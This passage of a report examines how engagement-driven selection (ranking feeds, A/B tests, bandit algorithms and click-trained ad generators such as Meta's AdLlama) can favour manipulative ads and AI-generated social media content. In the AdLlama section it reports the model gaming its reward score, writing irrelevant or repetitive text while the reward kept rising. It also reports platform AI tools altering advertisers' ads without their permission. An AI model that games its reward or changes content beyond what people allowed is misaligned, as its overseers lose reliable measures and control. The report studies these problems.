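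The pattern held on Mastodon, which lists posts chronologically, so a ranking algorithm can't be the whole explanation. Readers' own choices seem to produce much of it. Reliable news still got far more engagement in total, because people posted so much more of it. Much of the gap came from weak results for familiar outlets such as *The New York Times* and Reuters, rather than unusual success by low-quality sites. On X, the only one of the seven platforms to publish view counts, quality was about a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement, so an advantage in likes does not bring an equal advantage in reach.

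A website's reputation is also a poor guide to whether a particular post is true, and the evidence on whether false posts spread more than true ones is mixed. A well-known analysis of about 125,000 news stories on Twitter found that false stories spread farther and faster. Mosleh and colleagues object that its true stories were ones fact-checkers had thought worth checking, which are hardly typical of accurate news. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers* found that users of a Taiwanese forum reposted disinformation about vaccines half as often as true information, and propaganda twice as often. Grouping disinformation and propaganda together as "misinformation" would have hidden both effects.

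### What people click and what they say they want

Economists call what people choose their revealed preference and what they say they want their stated preference. A feed that ranks by engagement treats revealed preferences as a guide to stated ones. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well the two match on Twitter, now X. Twitter's algorithm at the time combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

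In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

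The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than recent tweets from accounts the readers followed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24) and left readers thinking worse of the other side (0.17). Readers' ratings gave little sign that they wanted this. They rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall (0.06) and rated its political tweets lower (0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

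This gap exists partly because people decide whether to click before they read the article, so a click rewards what the headline promises. If the article disappoints them, the software has already counted the click as a success. It can also count time spent on an infuriating post as a success. People also notice threats and conflict quickly and automatically, whereas asking them what they want to see invites reflection. Platforms do ask, but few users answer and every user produces clicks, so platforms have much more data on immediate reactions than on considered judgement.

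The toxicity researchers found the same split in a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts later, to measure how pleasant or unpleasant the posts were. The results varied, but ProMarket reports that some toxic posts made people curious while leaving them worse off by this measure.

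Stated preferences also have faults. Respondents may give the answer that makes them look good, which is one reason economists have traditionally trusted choices more. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets shown to each person by what that person said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, and most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side. People may, on reflection, endorse one-sided or unfair attacks on others.

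The audit captured a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, and authors learn to write what it rewards. However, an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on users' general hostility to the other party over up to three months.

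### Audiences that tire and metrics that wait

Upworthy's history shows that a technique can become less effective over time. Stories published one standard deviation later in the site's life had about 27% lower odds of being clicked, while wording that was one standard deviation more negative raised the odds by 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best when it was new to readers. Changes in Upworthy's audience or page design could also have contributed to the decline.

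Success probably hastened the decline. Rival publishers copied the headlines, and readers then saw the same style everywhere. Matias and colleagues recount that co-founder Peter Koechley apologised in March 2015, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". In 2016 Facebook announced that it had made such headlines less visible in its feed.

Audience fatigue doesn't necessarily stop manipulative content from winning A/B tests, which show different versions to different people at the same time and compare them only with each other. If readers grow tired of all Upworthy's headlines equally, the negative one still wins its test, but with a lower click rate. Fatigue changes the winner only when people tire of the manipulative variants faster than of the others. Even then, a generator that can easily produce new variants may produce one with a trick that readers haven't yet learned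 to recognise.

Slower metrics such as retention, the share of users who come back, can do more to discourage manipulative content, because a reader who feels cheated may stop visiting. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven content-ranking platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. They also cite an experiment in which ranking hostile tweets lower did not reduce liking and sharing. This is hard to reconcile with the 9% drop in time spent on Facebook, though the Facebook experiment removed posts and measured time, while the Twitter experiment moved posts down and measured likes and shares. Either way, more time on a site this month doesn't show that a user will still visit next year.

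Sellers can also count refunds and repeat purchases, much as Claude Hopkins judged advertisements by the cost of winning a customer. A false promise that a kettle boils in ten seconds will fail such a test within days. But deceptions that buyers don't discover won't affect these metrics. A buyer of the sleep supplement can't check whether one bad night damages the brain, and may well reorder out of fear. Selecting for repeat purchases could therefore favour lies that customers can't detect.

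### What language models expect people to like

A simulated audience, in which language models play viewers, customers or voters, is a cheap way to study selection, but it is informative only if the models respond to content roughly as people do. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this. They gathered 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Quora, Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Because votes depend heavily on how many people see a question, the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

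They then asked models from four families (DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama) to write answers aimed at each level of engagement, and scored the real and generated answers for logic, emotion and expressiveness. When the models aimed for higher engagement, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real answers with more explicit logic tended to get slightly fewer votes, and those with more emotion and memorable expression tended to get more.

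Zhang and colleagues tested how well one pattern predicts the other by training a simple program to rank answers from these scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, a program trained on generated answers scored 0.95 on other generated answers and −0.07 on real ones. A program trained on real answers scored 0.76 on generated ones, so the models do seem to raise some qualities that people respond to, but they put too much weight on logic. Models asked to judge real answers directly did little better, with rankings that scored between −0.13 and 0.18. They picked the most popular of four answers at most 16% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

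An experiment with a simulated audience could therefore show little drift towards emotional content even if a human audience would produce a lot. It could also show too much drift towards invented statistics and false explanations. These look like logic, and a model that rewards the appearance of reasoning might select them more strongly than people would. A company that screens its variants with simulated customers would make the same errors, and would show the public different manipulative content than if it had tested on real people.

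The study found associations but does not establish that emotion caused the votes. Votes also differ from clicks, and writing for a target level or judging answers isn't quite the same as playing a particular customer. Giving the models a real answer from the target level as an example helped somewhat, and programs trained on the resulting text scored between 0.07 and 0.16 on real answers.

People did not reject the models' logical style when they compared answers side by side. In 134 comparisons, 100 annotators chose which answer they would rather like or endorse. They chose the generated answer over the real one 60% of the time, although they thought the real one more human in 93% of cases. The answers differed in more than their logic, so this doesn't prove that people prefer a more logical style. But it suggests that careful readers comparing two answers may reward something different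 from people who vote while scrolling.

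## Generated advertisements tested on live audiences

Online advertising platforms now generate, test and reuse advertisements in one largely automatic process. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its version Advantage+. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies a budget, a country, some text and pictures, and an objective such as sales. Meta's software then chooses who sees which version, where they see it and what the advertiser pays to show it. When Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in August 2022, the software could test up to 150 combinations of text and pictures. Meta reported that in 15 A/B tests, these campaigns cost advertisers 12% less per purchase than their usual campaigns.

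### From product page to winning variant

Much of the selection happens before anyone sees an advertisement. *Interactor* (2026) describes a system for search advertising that collects titles, descriptions and pictures, some uploaded by the advertiser and some generated in advance. For the most valuable searches, it also writes new titles in real time. One advertisement can yield thousands of combinations. A ranking model scores them by predicting what the person searching will respond to, and only the top combination competes with other companies' advertisements.

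*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a workflow that Meta has used for three large optimisations. A language model writes candidate messages, a predictive model ranks them, and the ranking guides the language model as it writes a second batch. The software then ranks both batches together and sends only the best few messages to a live test. Live tests are noisy and can handle only a limited number of messages. During the test, the software shifts views away from the weaker messages. The process has two rounds of selection, with the second batch building on the results of the first, and real people take part only in the live test.

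Winning variants can also change the generator. According to *RELATE* (2026), most systems first generate advertisements and then use click records to adjust the model. *RELATE* combines the two steps by training the model directly on online performance. The training objective can be the click rate or the share of views that end in both a click and a purchase. The advertiser's business aims and the correctness of the text act as constraints. The correctness constraint could keep out invented facts, but text that matches the product page can still work by frightening people.

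### A/B tests and bandits

A/B tests usually assign viewers to versions at random. This makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in clicks probably comes from the advertisements. The drawback is that half the viewers in a two-version test see the worse version until the test ends, and with 500 versions, nearly all viewers see a version other than the best one.

Bandit algorithms reduce this waste by shifting views while the test is running. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide coins between trying each machine and playing the one that has paid best so far. One common method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible click rates for each version. For every new view, the software draws a random value from each range and shows the version with the highest draw. If a frightening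 sleep advertisement has 20 clicks from its first 1,000 views and a calm one has 10 from 1,000, the frightening one gets about 96% of the next views. The calm one gets the rest, in case its early results were bad luck.

An A/B test ends with a result, and somebody may read the winning advertisement before the company runs it everywhere. With a bandit algorithm, the test gradually turns into the campaign, so there is no obvious point for that review. The algorithm also responds mainly to outcomes that arrive quickly. If buyers ask for refunds three weeks later, the software has already spent most of the budget on the version that misled them.

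Both methods can pick the wrong winner when each version gets few views. Suppose two versions have true click rates of 1.0% and 1.1%. After 2,000 views each, the worse version has more clicks about 35% of the time. To detect the difference 80% of the time at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the company needs about 163,000 views of each version. Few small advertisers can afford that many views for each of two versions, let alone 500.

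A more serious problem arises when different people see different versions. Suppose that the first few clicks on the frightening advertisement come from people who sleep badly, so the delivery software shows it mostly to them:

| Viewers | Frightening version | Calm version |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sleepers | 160 clicks from 8,000 views (2.0%) | 48 clicks from 2,000 views (2.4%) |
| Good sleepers | 8 clicks from 2,000 views (0.4%) | 40 clicks from 8,000 views (0.5%) |
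| Everyone | 168 clicks from 10,000 views (1.7%) | 88 clicks from 10,000 views (0.9%) |

The calm version does better with both groups, yet the frightening one appears to do better overall by almost two to one. Assigning people to versions at random does not solve this problem if the delivery software decides which of the people assigned to each version see it. An advertiser could conclude from such a test that frightening advertisements work better and write more of them. The same distortion can hide a real advantage for manipulation if the software happens to send the manipulative version to people who rarely click.

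### AdLlama

The most detailed public account of an advertising generator trained on audience response is Meta's *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). It describes AdLlama, a model behind a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser enters a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the tool suggests variations. The advertiser can pick some, edit them, ask for more or ignore them, and can run at most five versions in one advertisement.

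Meta released the first version of the tool in November 2023. It had trained the model to imitate advertisements that a larger language model had rewritten following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". The second version was also trained on examples by human contractors, but neither version was trained on data about which texts people clicked.

AdLlama added that information in two steps. Advertisers on Facebook had long been testing several human-written texts with the same picture, title and targeting. From these records the researchers built about 7 million pairs of texts and marked the one with the higher click rate in each. Every text had at least 2,000 views. They then trained a reward model, a program that gives each text a score r, so that the predicted chance of text A beating text B is

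1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In the second step, they trained the language model to write texts that maximise

r − β × (KL divergence from the earlier model) − α × (length of the text)

where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty is the usual one in RLHF. The second was necessary because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

On pairs it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the more clicked text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors must come from noise in the click rates, since a text needed only 2,000 views to be included. The two texts in each pair also had the same targeting settings but may have reached different viewers, since Meta's software was already favouring the better-performing texts during delivery. The reward model may therefore have learned partly which texts the software showed to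 people who click a lot.

With enough training, the model also learned to game the score, so its reward kept rising while its writing became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the model. These checks are good at catching gibberish, but a fluent false promise that attracts clicks would score well on both reward models, so catching it would depend on the human judges.

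The live test ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, and covered 34,849 US advertisers and about 640,000 text variations. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. The researchers counted clicks and views on Facebook's mobile feed for advertisements meant to prompt an immediate response, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.03), and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The unadjusted gap was larger, at 3.44% against 3.04%. Clicks rose while views did not, so the higher rate doesn't come from a fall in views.

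AdLlama also led advertisers to create more variants. Those who had it created an average of 19.9 text variations over the ten weeks, 18.5% more than the other group's 16.8, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. It also means that more variants competed for the same views.

The researchers counted clicks, views, advertisements and variations, but did not measure deception or harm to users. They used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a stable signal, so the experiment can't show whether the extra clicks led to purchases or regret. The discussion of limitations mentions creativity, compliance with the advertiser's instructions and the variety of advertisements on the platform, but not truthfulness. The extra clicks could have come from clearer offers, more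 misleading ones, or both.

AdLlama's drift towards manipulation, if any, was probably limited because the model had only one round of training, on texts that people had written and published, and because an advertiser had to select each generated text before the public saw it. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeatedly feeding the results of AI-written advertisements back into training. The model could then discover styles that no copywriter had tried, including manipulative ones. They also suggest giving more weight to texts that advertisers are likely to select. An honest advertiser would reject false texts, but one who cares only about sales might not.

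### Meta's tools since AdLlama

Meta has since automated more of the process. Meta (2025) told investors that its "completely end-to-end AI-powered ad tools" had passed an annual run rate of $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The figure doesn't show how much of it went to advertisements with AI-generated content, because the tools also handle budgets and targeting. Meta also uses two systems to select which advertisements can appear. Andromeda, unveiled in December 2024, narrows tens of millions of candidates to thousands while a page loads, and a model called GEM then ranks them.

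In June 2026 Meta announced a suite in which advertisers supply only context and guidance (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists new tools for making advertisements, testing them and generating their text. Ads Creative Studio followed in October and makes versions of the same video with different sound, lengths, captions or final scenes (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*).

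Image generation has moved more slowly than Meta planned. MediaPost's *Meta Adding 'Reasoning' Image-Generator To Ad Suite* (2026) reported in July that Meta would soon add Muse Image, a new image model, to Advantage+. On 9 November the advertising agency Brainlabs said it was still coming.

### Advertisements that nobody at the company approved

With AdLlama, the advertiser chose the generated text, but some advertisers say Meta's newer tools have changed their advertisements without permission. In Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), Brie Read, chief executive of the clothing brand Snag Tights, said the company began noticing AI-generated changes in the summer of 2025. The company later told customers on Facebook that it had opted out of every AI feature it could, and that part of its budget had paid for tests of AI content it did not want. Meta turned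 off the testing for Snag Tights' account when the company asked.

The agency Formada Social also told Marketing Brew that AI features switched back on when it duplicated approved advertisements. Curtis Howland of Misfit Marketing also described an advertisement for a patio company in which the software had stretched the picture until grass seemed to grow on the patio. Meta spokesperson Simone Levien replied that advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing at any time in their account settings. She said Meta runs the tests on "a small share of ad impressions" to improve performance, and declined to comment on the record about individual cases.

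A Business Insider investigation found similar problems, including gibberish text, mangled limbs and products that no longer looked like the real ones, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* gives two examples from the advertising consultant Jessica Gleim. Meta's software suggested pictures that turned a pyjama dress into a shirt and trousers, and advertisements centred on men for a women-only networking group. The advertiser could reject these suggestions.

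Most of these changes look like mistakes and would probably lose clicks. Changes to the product are more worrying. Read argued that selling a handbag with a picture of one that never existed is "a scam", whatever produced the picture. An image model can easily make cloth look smoother or colours brighter than they are, and such a picture may well attract more clicks than an accurate one. If so, even a small test could favour the misleading picture, although nobody intended to mislead customers. None of the advertisers' accounts includes the test results that would show whether this happened.

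The discounts that appeared in November 2026 were a different sort of error. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen found that Meta's tools had added offers from a shop's website to its advertisements, even though the shop had turned promotions off in the original that it copied. A separate setting in Commerce Manager, Meta's tool for managing online shops, allowed this, and changing it stopped the offers from appearing in other campaigns. The discounts came from the shop's own site, so they weren't necessarily false, but the advertiser had not decided to use them there.

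The games publisher Finji made a more serious complaint against TikTok in early 2026. Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads* reports that followers alerted the company to altered advertisements running under its name. One showed the heroine of its game *Usual June*, a Black woman, in a bikini bottom with grossly exaggerated hips and thighs. Finji said it had turned off every AI option and could not see or edit the altered versions.

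TikTok first replied that it had found no evidence of AI-generated material. After Finji pressed further, TikTok said it was "no longer disputing whether this occurred" and acknowledged that the advertisement raised issues including unauthorised use of AI and sexualisation of the character. It then said the campaign had used a "catalog ads format" meant to show the benefits of combining picture carousels with video. According to Kotaku, TikTok did not guarantee an opt-out from this format. TikTok declined to comment to IGN, the games site that first reported the dispute in detail.

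The sexualised picture may be a stereotype that the image model produced on its first attempt, without any influence from audience clicks. TikTok has a feature, Smart Creative, that generates several versions of an advertisement and favours the ones people respond to, but Finji had turned it off, and a TikTok agent confirmed this.

In October 2026 Meta changed its contract terms to deal with such cases. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, cites Adweek's report that advertisers became "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features create or change, including features that Meta switches on. Earlier wording made advertisers responsible when they chose to use the tools. Meta told Adweek it was moving existing terms for generative AI into its main advertising terms. The change gives advertisers a stronger reason to check every variant, but at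 least one agency had already found unwanted changes in live campaigns and pulled the advertisements.

### When advertisers cannot learn why a variant won

Obama's campaign staff could see all their subject lines and eventually noticed that the winners were uglier and more anxious. Advertisers who leave the writing and testing to a platform may never notice such a pattern. *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a column in which Liz DeAngelis of Brainlabs makes this complaint. Traditionally, a team changes one thing, such as the opening line or the product photograph, and uses the result in its next campaign. If Meta keeps changing several things during a campaign without detailed reports, the team learns only that "Meta found something that worked."

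DeAngelis was defending the commercial value of knowing what works, and did not mention manipulation. She still recommended trying the tools on a small part of a campaign with a clear comparison. Her column contained no campaign data and no response from Meta. It described what could happen under continuous optimisation, but did not establish how often advertisers don't know what works.

Missing reports also remove a chance to notice manipulation that arises through audience selection. Marketers can stop using a false deadline if they see that it appears in all five of their best-performing advertisements, but a falling cost per sale alone gives them no reason to look. The platform has the records, though its staff might not read the advertisements either.

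Even complete records might not explain the result. When there are thousands of combinations and a different winner for each person, as in *Interactor*, most combinations have too few views to compare. A reward model's score predicts which text will do better but not why, so people would still have to read a large sample of winners and losers. The performance report may be the same whether the person receiving it knowingly keeps a lie because it sells or never learns that it was a lie.

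### Resilia's 8,000 advertisements

Resilia, a company that sells herbal supplements, has run a large number of generated advertisements. In a report for CNN, *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama*, Andrew (2026) found that the company had launched more than 8,000 advertisements through Google in about 18 months, or roughly 15 a day. About 7,000 appeared on YouTube, and about 480 more were on Meta's platforms when Andrew looked.

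Many of the advertisements are AI-generated musical cartoons built around ethnic stereotypes. In one, a landscaper sings about learning that a rich Jewish family's secret to long life is aged garlic. The video lasts about seven minutes, and the product goes unnamed for more than six of them. Others show loud Greek and Italian cruise passengers who eat constantly and stay slim, or a Black woman who transforms her body after her husband cheats on her. The songs promote oregano oil or garlic capsules.

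The volume of advertising is consistent with audience selection, since the stereotypes could have spread through Resilia's ads because videos containing them held attention or sold capsules. But it is also consistent with Resilia writing the stereotypes on purpose. Someone could have asked for a Jewish secret in the first prompt and then generated thousands of variations.

The generator might also have supplied the stereotypes. *AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content* (Ramesh, 2026) describes another YouTube video, promoting a self-improvement app called RiseGuide, that mocked accents and used racist imagery. Ramesh notes that models trained on biased data can reproduce stereotypes, and that the public cannot always identify where such advertisements come from.

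Resilia is also the top seller of oregano supplements on Amazon. That is consistent with the advertising working, but it doesn't show that the stereotypes caused the sales, since a low price or good placement on Amazon could matter more. The company's prompts, its spending on each video and the results of its tests would help settle the question. Dates in Google's public advertising library could provide weaker evidence. If the first few hundred videos were mostly free of stereotypes and later ones were full of them, testing would be a more plausible explanation, though a change of scriptwriter could produce the same pattern.

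Similar uncertainty surrounds some TikTok posts that Harrison Dupré (2026) describes in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*. GLP-1 drugs are injections that people use to lose weight. Each post from one account shows a crying AI-generated woman, then a loving message from a relative who has discovered her secret injections, and below it a reminder from an app called Enzo. The details change between posts, with a daughter replacing a sister or an office cubicle replacing a bedroom.

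These posts present invented people and messages as personal experience, so they come closer to the working definition of manipulation than an openly fictional cartoon does. They also look like variations on a successful original, but a marketer could have produced the whole series from one template before any of the posts had an audience.

### What field experiments have measured

Experiments give firmer evidence that generated advertisements can raise engagement. *Personalized AI video ads drew more clicks in a WhatsApp experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes one that Anuj Kapoor and Madhav Kumar ran with an Indian online retailer and more than 21,000 of its customers. The retailer sent each customer a WhatsApp message containing, at random, an AI-generated video based on their past purchases, a personalised picture or a generic video. The click rate for the personalised videos was 9.4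 percentage points higher than for the pictures and 6.5 points higher than for the generic videos.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The personalised video differed from the picture in format and production method, and from the generic video in personalisation as well. The retailer's marketing team also controlled the message, so the software had little opportunity to find a manipulative one. Each customer received only one message, and novelty may explain part of the result.

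The live test in *Interactor* was much larger, with more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million views. The new generator raised advertising revenue by 0.74% and the share of texts that human raters gave the top quality grade by seven percentage points. The company has used it for most of its search traffic since late May 2026. The rise in quality alongside revenue is mildly reassuring. A quality grade may penalise obvious falsehoods, but it does not measure whether the text exploits a weakness in the reader's judgement.

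Companies can also train generators on considered ratings instead of clicks. Miller (2026), in *Can AI Design a Better Ad?*, describes research by Mark Heitmann and colleagues, who asked people to rate online car advertisements for attention, interest, desire and readiness to act. They trained an image model on the highest-rated ones and had it advertise a new car. In the first study, its pictures averaged 4.55 out of 7, compared with 3.79 for real advertisements, and 47 of the 50 AI pictures scored above the real advertisements' average. Even the most attractive real advertisements scored lower than the AI ones, so attractiveness alone did not explain the gap. But people could give a high desire rating to an accurate picture of an appealing car or to a flattering picture of an ordinary one.

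Manipulation was not a reported outcome in the live experiments on AdLlama, the WhatsApp videos or *Interactor*. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* evaluates its workflow by whether good messages are included in the test, how well the final choice performs and how many clicks are lost during testing. A system could do well on all three measures by finding a false but effective message.

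Meta already has much of the data for a direct test. Its 7 million pairs of texts differ only in wording, and each text has a click rate. Independent raters who did not know which text had won could mark false claims, invented deadlines and exaggerated fears in a sample of the pairs. If the marked texts won more often than the others, that would be evidence that manipulative texts get more clicks from Facebook users, although differences in who saw each text could still affect the result. Rating texts from AdLlama and the imitation model in the same way would show whether training on clicks had made the generator more manipulative.

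## AI-generated media in social feeds

Audience selection can also happen without an advertiser. On a social platform, thousands of people and automated accounts post AI-generated pictures and videos. The platform's ranking software spreads the posts that hold attention, and the platform pays some creators by the number of views they get. Creators then notice what did well and make more of it. The audit of Twitter found that ranking by engagement can favour angry posts that readers don't say they want.

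Each AI-generated video costs almost nothing to make, so a creator can post huge numbers of them and hope that a few spread. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) cites the technology news site 404 Media, which calls AI slop (mass-produced, low-quality AI content) a "brute force" attack on ranking algorithms. The term means trying every possibility until one works, as a person might with a combination lock. If one post in 500 takes off, a person who posts once a day waits 500 days on average for a hit, while an automated account that posts 50 times a day waits ten.

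Ranking selects which clips spread, but new clips inherit their features through copying. A creator can reuse a successful clip's caption, describe the clip in a new prompt or give a video tool a still from it, without retraining a model. Video tools make copying even easier by offering thousands of ready-made templates, according to Li and Banks (2026) in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*.

### AI images on Facebook

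An early study of this kind of content, *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024), examined 125 Facebook Pages (public profiles for businesses, causes and the like) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. In April 2024 the Pages had an average of 146,681 followers and a median of 81,000. People saw the images hundreds of millions of times in total. One picture of a kitchen drew 1.9 million interactions and 40 million views, which put it among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. It came from a former cooking Page that had switched to AI-generated kitchens.

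Copying was easiest to see in the captions. "Made it with my own hands" appeared with pictures of invented people beside invented carvings or drawings, and "No one ever blessed me" with pictures of old people, amputees and babies. In January 2024 several Pages were posting cakes with a caption that began "This is my first cake", and by March posts with that wording had collected more than a million interactions. One Page got 209,000 reactions to a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, with the caption "Made it with my own hands!" The caption makes no sense there, so whoever posted it was probably reusing a formula without thinking about why it worked.

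Most of these captions fit the working definition of manipulative content, because they are appeals for praise or pity on behalf of people who don't exist. Many viewers seem to have believed them, and some congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting.

The Pages also tended to post in batches, for example a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then plates of sushi. A creator who dropped each theme when engagement fell would produce this pattern, but DiResta and Goldstein did not test whether the changes followed engagement. Several older Pages had switched from links to eye-catching AI pictures, perhaps because their operators thought Facebook's ranking favoured pictures.

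Facebook's recommendations gave such Pages an audience beyond their followers. Posts from sources that users had no connection to rose from 8% of Feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. After the researchers clicked on AI images about several themes, Facebook began showing them AI images about other themes. A click on an AI image of a cake can therefore lead Facebook to show the user an AI image of a baby, even if the two images come from different creators.

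The study can't show how common AI images were on Facebook. The researchers found some Pages by searching for repeated captions, so their sample probably contains more copying than Facebook as a whole. Some of the copying was also within a single business. Six Pages with more than 400,000 combined followers belonged, by their own description, to the "Pil&Pet Corporation". An owner who reuses a successful caption passes on its traits, but this doesn't show that competitors copy one another.

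### What platforms pay for

Many of the Facebook spam Pages made money by sending people to outside websites full of ads. Platforms also pay creators directly. According to Li and Banks, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program required at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days as of August 2026. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) found in *Just Another Hour on TikTok* that TikTok posts in April 2024 averaged a little over 2,000 views, but the most common count was about 100. An account whose posts all got 100 views would need 1,000 posts a month to qualify. In practice, a creator needs a few hits, and the easiest way to get them may be to post many variants.

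The most successful AI channels can earn a lot of money. Kapwing, a video-editing company, examined 15,000 YouTube channels, the 100 most popular in every country, and found 278 that carried only AI slop. The Guardian report *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* puts their combined audience at 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and their estimated revenue at $117 million a year. That averages about $420,000 per channel, although a few channels may account for most of the revenue. Anyone can use a channel's public view counts to work out roughly what it earns, which gives people a strong reason to imitate the successful ones.

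Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube treat AI-generated posts as ordinary user content under their existing rules, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, has said that the platform's ranking treats slop the same as human-made content. YouTube has gone somewhat further. In July 2025 it updated its guidelines to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content", and in January 2026 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a priority while promising to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026).

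YouTube's rule addresses repetition, not manipulation. A generator can easily change a clip's characters, setting and wording while keeping the trick that holds people's attention. Whether changing what platforms pay for would reduce manipulation is a question for the discussion of remedies.

Labels on AI content may affect selection too. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people engaged less with content that carried an AI label. If that holds in feeds, an unlabelled fake will get more engagement than the same fake with a label, and creators who copy successful posts will tend to leave the label off.

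Platforms often fail to add the label themselves. In August 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake", and checked 500 of them by hand. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified (fakes that a viewer could take for real). These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The typical deepfake probably reaches far fewer people, since the researchers collected posts that the platforms were already recommending.

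### How much of the feed is AI-generated

Estimates of how much media in social feeds is AI-generated range from under 1% to more than half, largely because researchers have counted different things. Steel and colleagues used the best sampling method. They worked out how TikTok numbers its posts, which allowed them to collect nearly every available post from one minute of each hour over a day in April 2024. Of about 1.9 million posts, 0.5% were tagged as containing AI-generated material. That figure is a minimum, since some AI posts had no tag, and the sample predates many of today's video generators.

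In June 2025 Stanusch and colleagues looked at the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, while the researchers found only 13 such posts on Instagram. Accounts that specialise in automated AI content posted more than 80% of the AI material on TikTok.

The highest figure comes from Kapwing. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to new users were AI slop, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. The study covered 10,742 videos, but those came from 20 popular categories, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *A TikTok nagyrészt AI szemetet lapátol az új felhasználók elé*. Kapwing separately examined the first 500 videos recommended to one new account, so the 59% seems to describe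 that account's feed. In Kapwing's YouTube test, 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) were AI-generated. According to The Decoder, none of the first 16 were, and the share then climbed steadily.

The proportion can be much lower in specialist subjects. Search Engine Journal cites a study that screened more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok and could identify 57 (5.3%) as AI-generated.

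Steel and colleagues measured a share of posts, while Kapwing's tests come closer to measuring a *reach-weighted rate*, the share of views that goes to content with a given trait. If AI content makes up a much larger share of views than of posts, ranking is probably favouring it. Kapwing cautioned that only Google knows whether YouTube's algorithm or the volume of uploads explains its result.

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that specialised text-to-video services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026. TikTok users made about 269 million posts on the day in April 2024 that Steel and colleagues studied, or 98 billion a year at that rate. Even if all the AI videos went to TikTok, they would make up only about 6% to 10% of posts, so volume alone is unlikely to fill 59% of a feed. The comparison is crude because the estimate leaves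 out AI avatars and edited footage, and much of it depends on one company's figures for Grok Imagine.

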